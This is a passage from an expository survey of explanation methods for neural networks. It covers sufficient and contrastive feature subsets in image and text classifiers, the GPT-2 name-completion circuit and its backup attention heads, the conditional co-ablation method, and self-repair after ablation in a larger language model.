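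Suppose the algorithm first hides "good", without lowering the model's score. It then returns "Tastes" and "refreshing" and hides them. On its own, "good" does not refer to taste, so the search ends with one subset. The algorithm misses the other subset because it shares a word with the first, and the algorithm never uses a word twice. Carter and colleagues chose non-overlapping subsets to limit the computation and keep the list short.

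Another of Camburu's models scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. It gives "The movie was good, it was actually nice." a score of 0.7. The only minimal sufficient subset for that score is "nice", whereas the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". Camburu considers both explanations correct, since the subset identifies the word the model used on this text and the Shapley values give each word's average effect over versions of the text with some words hidden.

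This is a case of preemption. The model doesn't check for "good" once it finds "nice", but if "nice" is removed, "good" determines the score instead. If any score of at least 0.6 counts as the same decision, "good" is a second sufficient subset, even though the model didn't use it for the original output. A list of sufficient subsets can therefore include backups as well as the words that produced the output.

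### Several parts of one photograph

In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues divided each of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. They then searched for minimal groups of patches that were sufficient to give the network at least 90% of the confidence it had when shown the full image.

The 49 patches have more than 500 trillion combinations, so the study used a beam search, which follows a fixed number of combinations at once. The search starts from the patches that a heat map ranks highest. At each step it tries adding 15 likely patches to each combination, one at a time, runs the network on the results and keeps the combinations with the highest confidence. About 80% of the images had a sufficient group of ten patches or fewer, at most about a fifth of the picture.

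Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two groups per image when groups can't share patches, and about five when two groups may share one patch. Their breakdown by image doesn't fit these averages. In the widest search without overlap, 79% of images had one group, 15% had two and about 3% had three or four, which averages roughly 1.2. With one shared patch allowed, 59% had one group and 31% had between two and five. By this breakdown, most images had one group, but a substantial minority had more than one.

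Shitole and colleagues display several sufficient groups together in a structured attention graph. The graph has three groups at the top that share as few patches as possible. Below each group, it shows versions with one patch deleted and the network's confidence in each. The deletions continue until the confidence falls below 40%. The graph shows both the alternative groups and how much each patch matters within a group.

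In a test of the graphs, 60 students saw either a graph or one of two kinds of heat map. For each of ten photographs, they chose which of two partly covered versions the network would classify with more confidence. Students with graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for those with heat maps and 5 expected from guessing. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the task used images with multiple explanations, so it tested the graphs where a single heat map is most likely to mislead. Other students saw only the sufficient groups, without the deletions below them, and did significantly worse than those with full graphs. Knowing which parts are sufficient was evidently less useful without knowing what happens when a part is incomplete.

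Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, require the visible pixels of a sufficient part to produce the same top label as the full image. They object to using confidence alone because the network may be even more confident in another label. Their program, MultEX, first ranks pixels by their approximate responsibility for the label. A cause is a minimal set of features whose joint change alters the output, and a feature's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest cause that includes it. Each input of OR has a responsibility of 1/2, because both must change, and each input of AND has a responsibility of 1. Exact responsibilities therefore distinguish the two functions, while integrated gradients and Shapley values do not.

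MultEX then moves a circular window over the image and hides everything outside it. If the network doesn't give the original label, MultEX enlarges the window and eventually moves it towards pixels with higher responsibility. Once the network gives that label again, MultEX discards the pixels inside the window that aren't needed to produce it. Finally, it selects as many of the resulting subsets as it can without exceeding a chosen amount of overlap.

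In 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs, MultEX found at least two non-overlapping parts that each gave the same top label on its own as the full image. When each part also had to keep 90% of the original confidence, this fell to 48%. The share of images with several sufficient parts therefore depends heavily on how closely each part must reproduce the original output.

The additional subsets can expose errors. For one photograph that a network labelled "tennis racket", MultEX found three sufficient parts. Two included part of the racket, but the third showed the player's shorts, and the network was slightly more confident in the label when given the shorts than when given either of the other parts. An explanation that showed only the racket would not have revealed that the shorts were enough to produce the label.

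### Sufficient, necessary and "complete"

In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) call a set of pixels sufficient if the network gives the original label when only those pixels are visible. They call it necessary, or contrastive, if hiding only those pixels changes the label, and complete if it is both sufficient and necessary and has no smaller part that is both.

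Either input is sufficient for OR, and either is necessary for AND, but for each function only the pair is both sufficient and necessary. The two functions therefore have the same complete explanation, which doesn't show whether the inputs duplicate one another.

A complete explanation in this sense can also leave out a cause. Suppose three people decide by majority vote, and all vote yes. Any two yes votes are sufficient for the result. They are also necessary, because changing both leaves only one yes vote. Two votes therefore form a complete explanation, even though the third has the same role. There are three such pairs, so a complete explanation need not be unique.

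Kelly and Chockler found that small sufficient parts often reproduced the label but not the confidence. In one photograph of a wash basin, the sufficient pixels gave the correct label with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image. The complete set raised the confidence to about 0.76, so some of the pixels outside it must have lowered the full image's confidence. Across their tests, a sufficient set took up about 4% of the image on average, and a complete set that also matched the original confidence took up about 53%.

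A sufficient part may stop being sufficient when more of the image becomes visible. A small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug, shown on a blank background, produced the right label. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt, although the network labelled the full photograph correctly.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Logic-based methods avoid this problem by considering every possible value of the other features. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the rest take. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values vary while the rest stay fixed.

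*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa, so each family determines the other. A hitting set of a family contains at least one member of every set in that family, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it does so.

To see why, suppose we fix some features and let the others vary. If all the features of some contrastive explanation are free, changing them can alter the prediction. To guarantee the prediction, we must therefore fix at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. This is also enough, because the free features then contain no set that could alter the prediction.

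| Case | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| OR, both inputs on | {x1}, {x2} | {x1, x2} |
| AND, both inputs on | {x1, x2} | {x1}, {x2} |
| "Tastes good, refreshing." | {Tastes, good}, {Tastes, refreshing} | {Tastes}, {good, refreshing} |
| Three yes votes | each of the three pairs | each of the three pairs |

The table for the beer review assumes that each word is either visible or hidden. A person who found the two contrastive explanations could work out both sufficient subsets, including the one that the backward search misses. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. The full set of explanations of either kind therefore includes every relevant feature, but a single explanation may leave some out.

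Contrastive explanations can also be easier to find. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing them first and then finding a smallest hitting set is often faster than searching directly for a smallest abductive explanation. Finding a smallest hitting set is still hard in the worst case, but modern solvers can often do it.

### When the full list is too long

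With three yes votes, a list of every minimal sufficient subset has three entries. With 21 yes votes, a majority takes 11, and the number of ways to choose 11 votes from 21 is

21! / (11! × 10!) = 352,716.

Each of these subsets is sufficient and none contains another, so a complete list must include them all. Yet nobody could learn much by reading that list, and the sentence "any 11 of the 21 votes are enough" contains the same information. A list of the votes that matter would be far shorter, with at most 21 entries. The backward search of Carter and colleagues would return just one subset, because after it sets 11 votes aside, the other 10 are not a majority.

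An input with n features can have at most as many minimal sufficient subsets as there are ways to choose half of the features, rounding down if n is odd. Chockler and colleagues derive this limit from Sperner's theorem, which gives the maximum size of a collection of sets in which none contains another. They show that a classifier can reach the limit, using the example of a network that checks whether at least half the pixels are green, applied to a completely green image. For a grid of 49 patches, the limit is about 63 trillion.

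Finding even one subset can be difficult. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes a class of logical problems in which the number of solver calls needed to find a minimal explanation grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. But each call may be slow, because the solver has to solve an NP problem. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

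Kelly and Chockler cite an earlier proof that deciding whether a set of pixels is a minimal sufficient explanation is co-NP-complete, and they prove the same for necessary and complete explanations. In such problems, a "no" answer is easy to confirm, here by showing a smaller sufficient part, but there is no known fast way to rule out every such part. Chockler and colleagues show that even when one explanation is already known, checking a different candidate is DP-complete, where DP is the class of problems that combine an NP condition with a co-NP condition.

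Finding the smallest sufficient subset is harder than finding one from which nothing can be removed. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that finding the smallest is NP-complete when a fixed baseline replaces the hidden features, and even harder when the prediction must stay the same under every change within a given range. With a fixed baseline and n features, it is also NP-hard to guarantee a subset within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any positive ε, so even very loose guarantees are intractable for large n. These theorems concern worst-case networks and inputs, so they don't show that approximate searches will do badly on ordinary ones.

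### Subsets that exist only when the rest is hidden

A photograph with 95% of its pixels blacked out looks nothing like the images a network was trained on. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) uses the term "overinterpretation" for cases where networks confidently classify an image from parts that contain no meaningful features. For example, a cancer classifier might give the same confident answer when only a ruler in the medical image is visible. The paper treats such parts as evidence of a fault in the network. Combining several networks or randomly hiding parts of the input reduces the fault but doesn't remove it.

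Bassan and colleagues also raise the possibility that the network's response to such an unusual input may be a poor guide to its response to a normal one. In the case of the tennis player's shorts, the network may have learned that sports clothing goes with rackets, or it may produce the label only because the rest of the photograph is missing.

Camburu gives an example in which the model's rules determine which words affected the score. The model scores taste by assigning each opinion word to the nearest aspect of the beer. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." it assigns the first "amazing" to taste and the second to smell. Hiding everything except "Tastes" and the second "amazing" leaves taste as the nearest aspect. These two words are therefore a minimal sufficient subset, although the second "amazing" had no effect on the taste score for the original review.

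The stricter abductive definition excludes this false subset because the second "amazing" and "Tastes" are not enough for every way of hiding the other words. If "smell" is visible and the first "amazing" is hidden, the second "amazing" goes back to describing the smell, and the taste score disappears. For images, though, requiring a subset to work for every possible value of the other pixels introduces even stranger inputs than a blank background.

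Bassan and colleagues respond by changing how the network is trained. Their network produces a prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for each input feature. The features whose numbers exceed a threshold form its explanation. During training, the network processes each input a second time with the features outside the explanation replaced. The replacement values can come from a fixed baseline, random sampling, or a search for values that change the prediction. Training penalises wrong predictions, any change of prediction on the second pass, and large explanations.

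This makes partly hidden inputs a normal part of the network's training, and it takes much less time than searching for a subset afterwards. Bassan and colleagues report that the subsets were small and reliably preserved the prediction, and that the network's accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary networks. The approach requires training a new network, so it can't explain one already in use. It also gives only one subset for each input, so it doesn't show whether another part would have been sufficient too.

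### Causes among inputs that depend on one another

Tables of personal data pose a similar problem, because changing one entry may make others implausible. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, consider a network that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. High income can lead to high expenses, and expenses affect cash flow. Changing only the income may therefore produce a record that no real applicant could have.

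They represent these dependencies as equations and use Halpern's definition of a cause. Under this definition, changing the cause must change the prediction, if necessary while some other features are held at their actual values. The remaining features take the values given by the equations, and no smaller part of the cause may pass the same test.

Each feature can therefore be changed, held fixed or left to follow its equation. For 28 yes-or-no features, this gives 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion, combinations. To avoid checking them one by one, the algorithm of Strobel and colleagues starts with a candidate cause and leaves the treatment of the other features undecided. It calculates a range for each undecided feature, then passes these ranges through the equations and then the network to get a range that must contain every possible output. This technique is called bound propagation.

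If the whole range leaves the prediction unchanged, the algorithm discards all the combinations the range covers. If the whole range changes the prediction, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the problem in two, holding one undecided feature fixed in one half and letting it follow its equation in the other, and calculates new ranges. This is called branch and bound. The algorithm starts with the smallest candidates and skips any that contain a known cause, so the final list contains exactly the minimal causes.

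The algorithm could list all the minimal causes within three minutes per problem for problems with up to 28 features, far fewer than the thousands of pixels in a photograph. In a case study of a US food assistance programme, ignoring the dependencies more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of those causes were spurious. Both results assume that the equations describe the dependencies correctly.

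Strobel and colleagues found that 68.7% of the predictions in their experiments had more than one minimal cause. They describe such causes as independent reasons for a prediction, but having several causes doesn't imply having several sufficient parts. When the inputs don't depend on one another, these causes are the contrastive explanations. If both inputs are true, AND therefore has two causes, because changing either input alters the output, whereas OR has only one, which consists of both inputs together. To find out whether separate parts of the input would each have been enough, we would have to calculate the minimal hitting sets of the causes.

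## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 and its backup heads

The components inside a network may duplicate one another, as words in a review or patches of a photograph can. A well-documented example is a circuit that completes sentences with a name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

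### The task and the heads that carry it out

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to collect the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured the model's performance by the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score the model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

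To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output. Each head adds its result to a running sum, called the residual stream, which later layers read and from which the model computes the final scores. A head can therefore affect the output directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues separated the two with a technique they call path patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store every head's activation from both runs.
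2. Run the original sentence again, giving one head its activation from the version with unrelated names and holding all the other heads at their original activations.
3. Measure how far the logit difference falls. Because no other head could respond, the fall is the head's direct effect.

The same procedure can measure a head's effect on a particular later head instead of on the output. Repeating it from the output back to the first layers produced a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

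| Class | Heads | What they pass on |
|---|---:|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Information about the first "John", to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | The position of the first "John", to the second "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | The same position, found through the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | A signal to the end of the sentence that steers the name movers away from "John" |
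| Name movers | 3 | The name "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | A reduction in the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly the name "Mary", once the name movers are gone |

The three name movers directed 59% of their attention, on average, to the indirect object. To check that they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers reliably lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when it is confidently wrong.

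The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals about "John": which name it is, and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences, so that each signal pointed either to John, as it should, or to Mary. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals correct, 1.77 with only the position correct, −0.99 with only the name correct, and −3.16 with neither. The interaction between the signals is

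3.55 − 1.77 − (−0.99) + (−3.16) = −0.39,

which is small beside the total change of 6.71. Two causes are at work here at the same time, but their effects nearly add up, so a researcher who changes either signal alone will detect it.

The circuit also helped predict the model's mistakes. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%. A control sentence about John lowered the share to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

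All 26 components are attention heads. GPT-2 also has a layer of neurons, called an MLP, after each layer of heads, and Wang and colleagues left these in place in the main experiments. When they separately tested the MLPs, ablating any single one after the first had little effect, but ablating all of these later MLPs together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how the heads route the names, but does not list every component the output depends on.

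### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by ablating every head outside it and running the model with only the circuit intact. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's activation with its average over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences share, such as their grammar, and removes the information about which name occurs twice. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) that of a circuit C.

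Faithfulness requires a small gap between the circuit and the model:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, which is 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

A faithful circuit may still leave out a cause. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and completes the task if either of them works. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, although the model uses both. Wang and colleagues therefore define completeness by what happens when the same heads are removed from the circuit and from the model. For every subset K of the circuit, the gap

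|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K is the circuit without the heads in K. If C₁ is the proposed circuit and K is all of C₁, nothing is left of the circuit, but the model still succeeds through C₂. The large gap exposes the omission.

Minimality guards against padding. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which removing v makes a clear difference:

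|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

The set K is needed because removing a redundant head changes nothing while its duplicate is present. If the circuit consists of both C₁ and C₂, removing a head from C₁ has no effect until C₂ is removed too.

Every head in the IOI circuit passed the minimality test, but some passed only narrowly. Even after the set K chosen for the test was removed, removing either of the two weakest backup heads changed the logit difference by only 0.04, or about 1% of the model's total.

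Completeness is harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole classes such as all the name movers, and found only small gaps. They then built subsets one head at a time. At each step they picked a few heads at random and added the one whose removal changed the circuit's performance most. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of the subsets combined two name movers with two induction heads and a previous-token head. The circuit was therefore incomplete by their own criterion, though they could not say what it was missing.

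"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit, with no backup or negative name movers and fewer of the early heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full 26-head circuit's. But removing whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit showed that the circuit was incomplete, because the model kept working where the circuit failed. Faithfulness alone would have given a researcher no reason to include the backup heads.

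### What happened when the name movers were removed

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any heads, since each class seemed to contain several doing the same job. They mean-ablated all three name movers together and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

"Interpretability in the Wild" repeated the search for direct effects in the altered model and found that some heads that previously had little influence now supported the correct name. It kept the eight heads whose effect exceeded 2% and that belonged to no other class, a choice the paper describes as arbitrary. Four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two attended mainly to "John".

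Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might be the reason GPT-2 has backup heads. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which favors networks that still work when some parts are missing. Wang and colleagues did not test this hypothesis.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured the damage more fully in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using zero ablation on 96 sentences from one template. The intact model had a logit difference of 2.57 on these sentences.

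| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from removing each head alone | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name movers caused a drop of 0.28, or 11%, compared with the 5% drop that Wang and colleagues measured. The two experiments used different types of ablation and different sentences, so comparing the figures doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

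Removing all eleven heads caused a drop of 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven separate drops. Removing the backups caused a drop of 0.30 in the intact model, but a further 1.02 after the name movers had been removed. The difference of 0.72 is the interaction between the two groups, which are partly redundant, like the inputs of an OR gate.

The eleven heads are still not the whole explanation. With all of them gone, the logit difference was 1.27, about half its original value. Gong and colleagues also calculated how much each group of heads added directly to the logit difference, before and after the name movers were removed:

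| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, but that made up for less than half of the loss. The heads outside both groups made up for about as much, because their contribution to the correct name went from negative to positive. Wang and colleagues had seen part of this in 2022, when they ablated the name movers and found that the negative name movers' contributions to "Mary" became less negative, with one turning positive.

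### Conditional co-ablation

To find the backup heads in 2022, researchers had to search the damaged model again, using a measure designed for this one task. Gong and colleagues developed a general method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), for finding heads that become more important when others are missing. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. CoAx then ablates each other head u twice, once in the intact model and once in the model without S, and compares the effects.

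Let z be the list of logits for all possible next words, with a subscript for whatever has been removed. Removing u changes the logits by

δ(u) = z − z_u in the intact model, and
δ(u | S) = z_S − z_{S∪u} once S is gone.

The CoAx score is the growth in the size of this change:

score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)].

The score is 0 for a head that matters equally in both conditions, however important it is, and positive for a head that matters only after S is removed.

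The function E measures the size of a change v over the whole vocabulary. If the intact model gives word i the probability pᵢ, and v̄ is the average change weighted by these probabilities, then E(v) is the average over all test sentences of

Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)².

This is a variance, so it ignores any amount added equally to every logit, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. It gives more weight to words to which the model assigns higher probability. The calculation needs no list of correct answers. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it takes 283 runs over the sentences in addition to the intact run.

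### Why one condition is not enough

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head as long as the model is intact. Their proof constructs a small model in which q is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is not. A backup b and an irrelevant head n both have an activation of 1, and the score of the correct word rises by

q + (1 − q)b.

When q is 1, the total is 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating b has no effect and its gradient is 0. The same is true of n, which does not appear in the formula. When q is 0, the total equals b, so ablating the backup removes the correct answer, while ablating n still has no effect. The formula expands to q + b − qb, which is the OR function with the primary set and the backup as its inputs.

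The proof covers scores that use only a head's own activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone, so it does not rule out every measurement on the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that heads whose outputs rise and fall with those of the name movers are often backups. The backups also attended to the indirect object 5.8 times as strongly as other heads did. Both clues are available without ablation, but the first requires comparing heads with one another, and the second requires knowing what a name mover does.

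A second proposition identifies what CoAx measures. With a single primary head s, the effects of the two ablations are related by

δ(u | s) = δ(u) + I(u, s),

where I(u, s) is the damage from removing both heads minus the damage from removing each alone. This is the interaction from the toy functions with its sign reversed, because it counts losses instead of gains, so redundancy comes out positive. For the two groups of heads in GPT-2, the same equation is 1.02 = 0.30 + 0.72.

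With a larger primary set, the change is the sum of all the interactions that involve u and at least one member of S:

δ(u | S) − δ(u) = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), over every non-empty subset R of S.

The damage from removing any set of heads is a sum of interactions, one for each non-empty subset of that set. If the damage from removing a set S is subtracted from the damage from removing S and another head u together, all the interactions without u cancel. The difference is the effect of removing u alone plus u's interactions with members of S.

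Three name movers have seven non-empty subsets, so the sum for each candidate has seven terms: three interactions with one name mover, three with two and one with all three. CoAx calculates only their total, using two ablations, so it cannot show which name mover a backup replaces. Interactions of opposite sign may also cancel in the total.

### Finding the documented backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether CoAx ranks the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidates. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. A random ranking would score 0.5.

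| Ranking | Conditions measured | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---:|
| Effect of ablating the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP*, a gradient-based estimate of that effect | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| CoAx | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. When Gong and colleagues calculated AtP* in both and took the difference, the result scored 0.938, almost the same as CoAx. The choice of ablation mattered less. CoAx scored between 0.961 and 0.974 when they used averages, values from other sentences or random noise instead of zeros.

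Although the ROC-AUC was high, only four of the eight documented backup heads were among the eight highest-ranked heads, and about six were in the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put all eight in the top 20, with a ROC-AUC of 0.984. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction as their main method because the interaction formula applies to it directly and because division is unstable when the first effect is close to zero.

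The documented backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to damage in general. To test this, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random groups of three heads and selected the 16 most similar to the name movers. They matched the groups on depth, on how much removing them hurt performance on the task, and on how much it changed the output. When they removed these groups instead of the name movers, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.40 on average, slightly worse than chance.

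The main test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads whose influence had grown, which is close to what CoAx does. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing any heads. They chose heads that attend to the indirect object and copy names but add little to the answer. Three of the five were documented backups. CoAx scored 0.983 against this list, compared with 0.444 for ablation in the intact model, so its success does not depend on how the first list was made. The simple measure of which heads rise and fall together did nearly as well, at 0.955.

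### From a ranking to a fuller circuit

A head may rank highly without helping to preserve the answer. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers and holding the eight highest-ranked heads at the outputs they had in the intact model, so that they could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. It fell by 0.57 when they held the documented backups instead, and by 0.27 when they held eight random heads.

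Holding fixed the eight heads that AtP* ranked highest caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. This is consistent with the large change in the other 133 heads. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the documented list may be incomplete, and warn that a larger loss in this test does not mean that a set of heads better matches the missing part of the circuit.

They then added the eight heads chosen by CoAx to a circuit without backups. Their measure of incompleteness is narrower than the one from 2022. It compares how much the logit difference drops when the name movers are removed from the full model with how much it drops when they are removed from the circuit. Adding the CoAx heads reduced the gap between the two drops from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a gap of 0.50. The circuit with the documented backups had a gap of 0.30.

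This shows that the extended circuit responds to one particular removal more like the model does. Wang and colleagues required the match to hold for every subset of the circuit, and their largest gaps came from other subsets. A circuit can also match the model on a single removal while including the wrong heads. Including the eight heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed reduced the gap further, to 0.18, though only one of the eight was a documented backup.

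As a stricter check, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with each selected group, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The logit difference was off by 0.99 on average for the CoAx heads, compared with 1.24 for random heads. They call the CoAx result a close match, which seems generous on this measure, but the match was much better for the probabilities of all possible next words.

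No other model has a documented list of backup heads for this comparison. Gong and colleagues instead studied eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The models had to continue a sequence of random words the second time it appeared. The primary set was the four strongest induction heads, and CoAx chose ten more.

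In all eight models, removing the ten chosen heads along with the primary set did more damage than removing ten random heads with it. In five of the eight, it also did more damage than removing the next ten induction heads. Averaged over model families, however, AtP* did slightly better than CoAx, even though it used only the intact model. A method can do well on this test by choosing any heads that matter for the task, whether or not they were dormant, so the test is weaker evidence about backups than the GPT-2 results.

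In a different test, Gong and colleagues measured how much of the lost performance each head restored and compared this with its CoAx score. Across twelve combinations of sentence template and primary set in GPT-2, the correlation was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12.

### The first causes must already be known

The researcher has to supply the primary set that CoAx starts from. The set need not be complete, since the ROC-AUC was still 0.94 with only one of the three name movers. Including wrong heads did more harm. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.74. Starting from the S-inhibition heads gave 0.69, and starting from the induction heads gave 0.36.

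Wang and colleagues could find the name movers first because they measured direct effects on the output. Other cases may offer no such starting point. Mueller observes that causes are easier to search for under preemption, since a researcher can ablate a known cause and see whether another appears. With overdetermination, it isn't clear which components to remove together. CoAx can't find the first cause, though it would find the second if it were given the first.

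A search based on single ablations could easily have underestimated the name movers too, because the drops from removing each one separately added up to only 0.30 out of 2.57.

### Whether a silent backup is a cause

Suppose a backup head adds nothing while the name movers are working and takes over only when they are removed. On the earlier account of preemption, it is like the second rock, which never reaches the bottle. The backup head did not help produce "Mary" on the intact run, and removing it would have changed nothing. It explains why the model would still have answered "Mary" if the name movers had failed, so it accounts for the model's robustness but not for this particular answer.

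The completeness criterion nevertheless requires a circuit to include the backup heads. If a circuit contains only the name movers, removing them leaves it empty while the model still performs the task, so the gap is large. Wang and colleagues describe a complete circuit as one that includes every component the model uses to perform the task. The formula matches that description when two circuits work at the same time. When a backup is inactive, however, the formula penalises a circuit for leaving out a component that the model did not use on the intact run, so a circuit can list every cause of an output and still fail the test.

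Which list of heads is more useful depends on the purpose. An explanation of how the model arrived at "Mary" can omit inactive backup heads, but anyone trying to stop the model from completing such sentences needs a list that includes them, because removing only the name movers will barely affect its completions.

A CoAx score is calculated entirely from the model's outputs, so it does not show whether a head was silent and cannot distinguish preemption from overdetermination. Measuring the head's own activity on the intact run can distinguish them.

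In GPT-2 the backup heads were less active on the intact run, but together they still added 0.57 to the logit difference. Removing a single backup lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.046 in the intact model and 0.102 after the name movers were removed. As Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the backups' effect grew at each step. Mueller's classification of backup heads as preemption therefore does not fit these eight heads cleanly.

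A list of causes of the exact logit difference should include the backup heads, with the contributions they made on the intact run. The further 1.11 they add after the name movers are removed belongs in an explanation of robustness. If the outcome to be explained is only that "Mary" scores higher than "John", it typically does not depend on the backup heads, since removing all eight leaves an average difference of 2.27.

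Researchers disagree about how many of the compensating heads are idle on the intact run. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that seven of the ten heads they could test in the IOI circuit already oppose the name movers' signal before ablation, so ablation releases an existing effect instead of activating idle heads. If they are right, those seven heads also help cause the intact output, because they lower the correct name's score while the name movers raise it.

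## Whether models repair themselves when a component is removed

The backup heads belong to one circuit in one small model, but researchers have since found a similar effect in much larger models and on ordinary text. They call it self-repair. After a researcher removes a component, later components change their contributions, and part of the model's original behaviour survives. Researchers disagree about what those later components were doing before the removal.

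### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The study used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball".

They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer and by its total effect, which also includes the resulting changes in later layers. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt, a method called resample ablation.

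McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer usually did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone should cause, even though later layers may also rely on its output, which would add to the damage. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads in place of lost ones.

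The ablation also affected the MLP layers late in the network, which normally lower the score of the leading answer. Attention gave that answer less support than before, and the MLP layers lowered its score by less.

Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. Attention layers contributed more after ablations early in the network, while at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers. The response at layer 23 was also close to proportional to the removed layer's direct effect, and a straight line relating the two explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts.

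Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain the backup heads in GPT-2. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training updates may occasionally damage a component, which would favour networks that can tolerate the damage.

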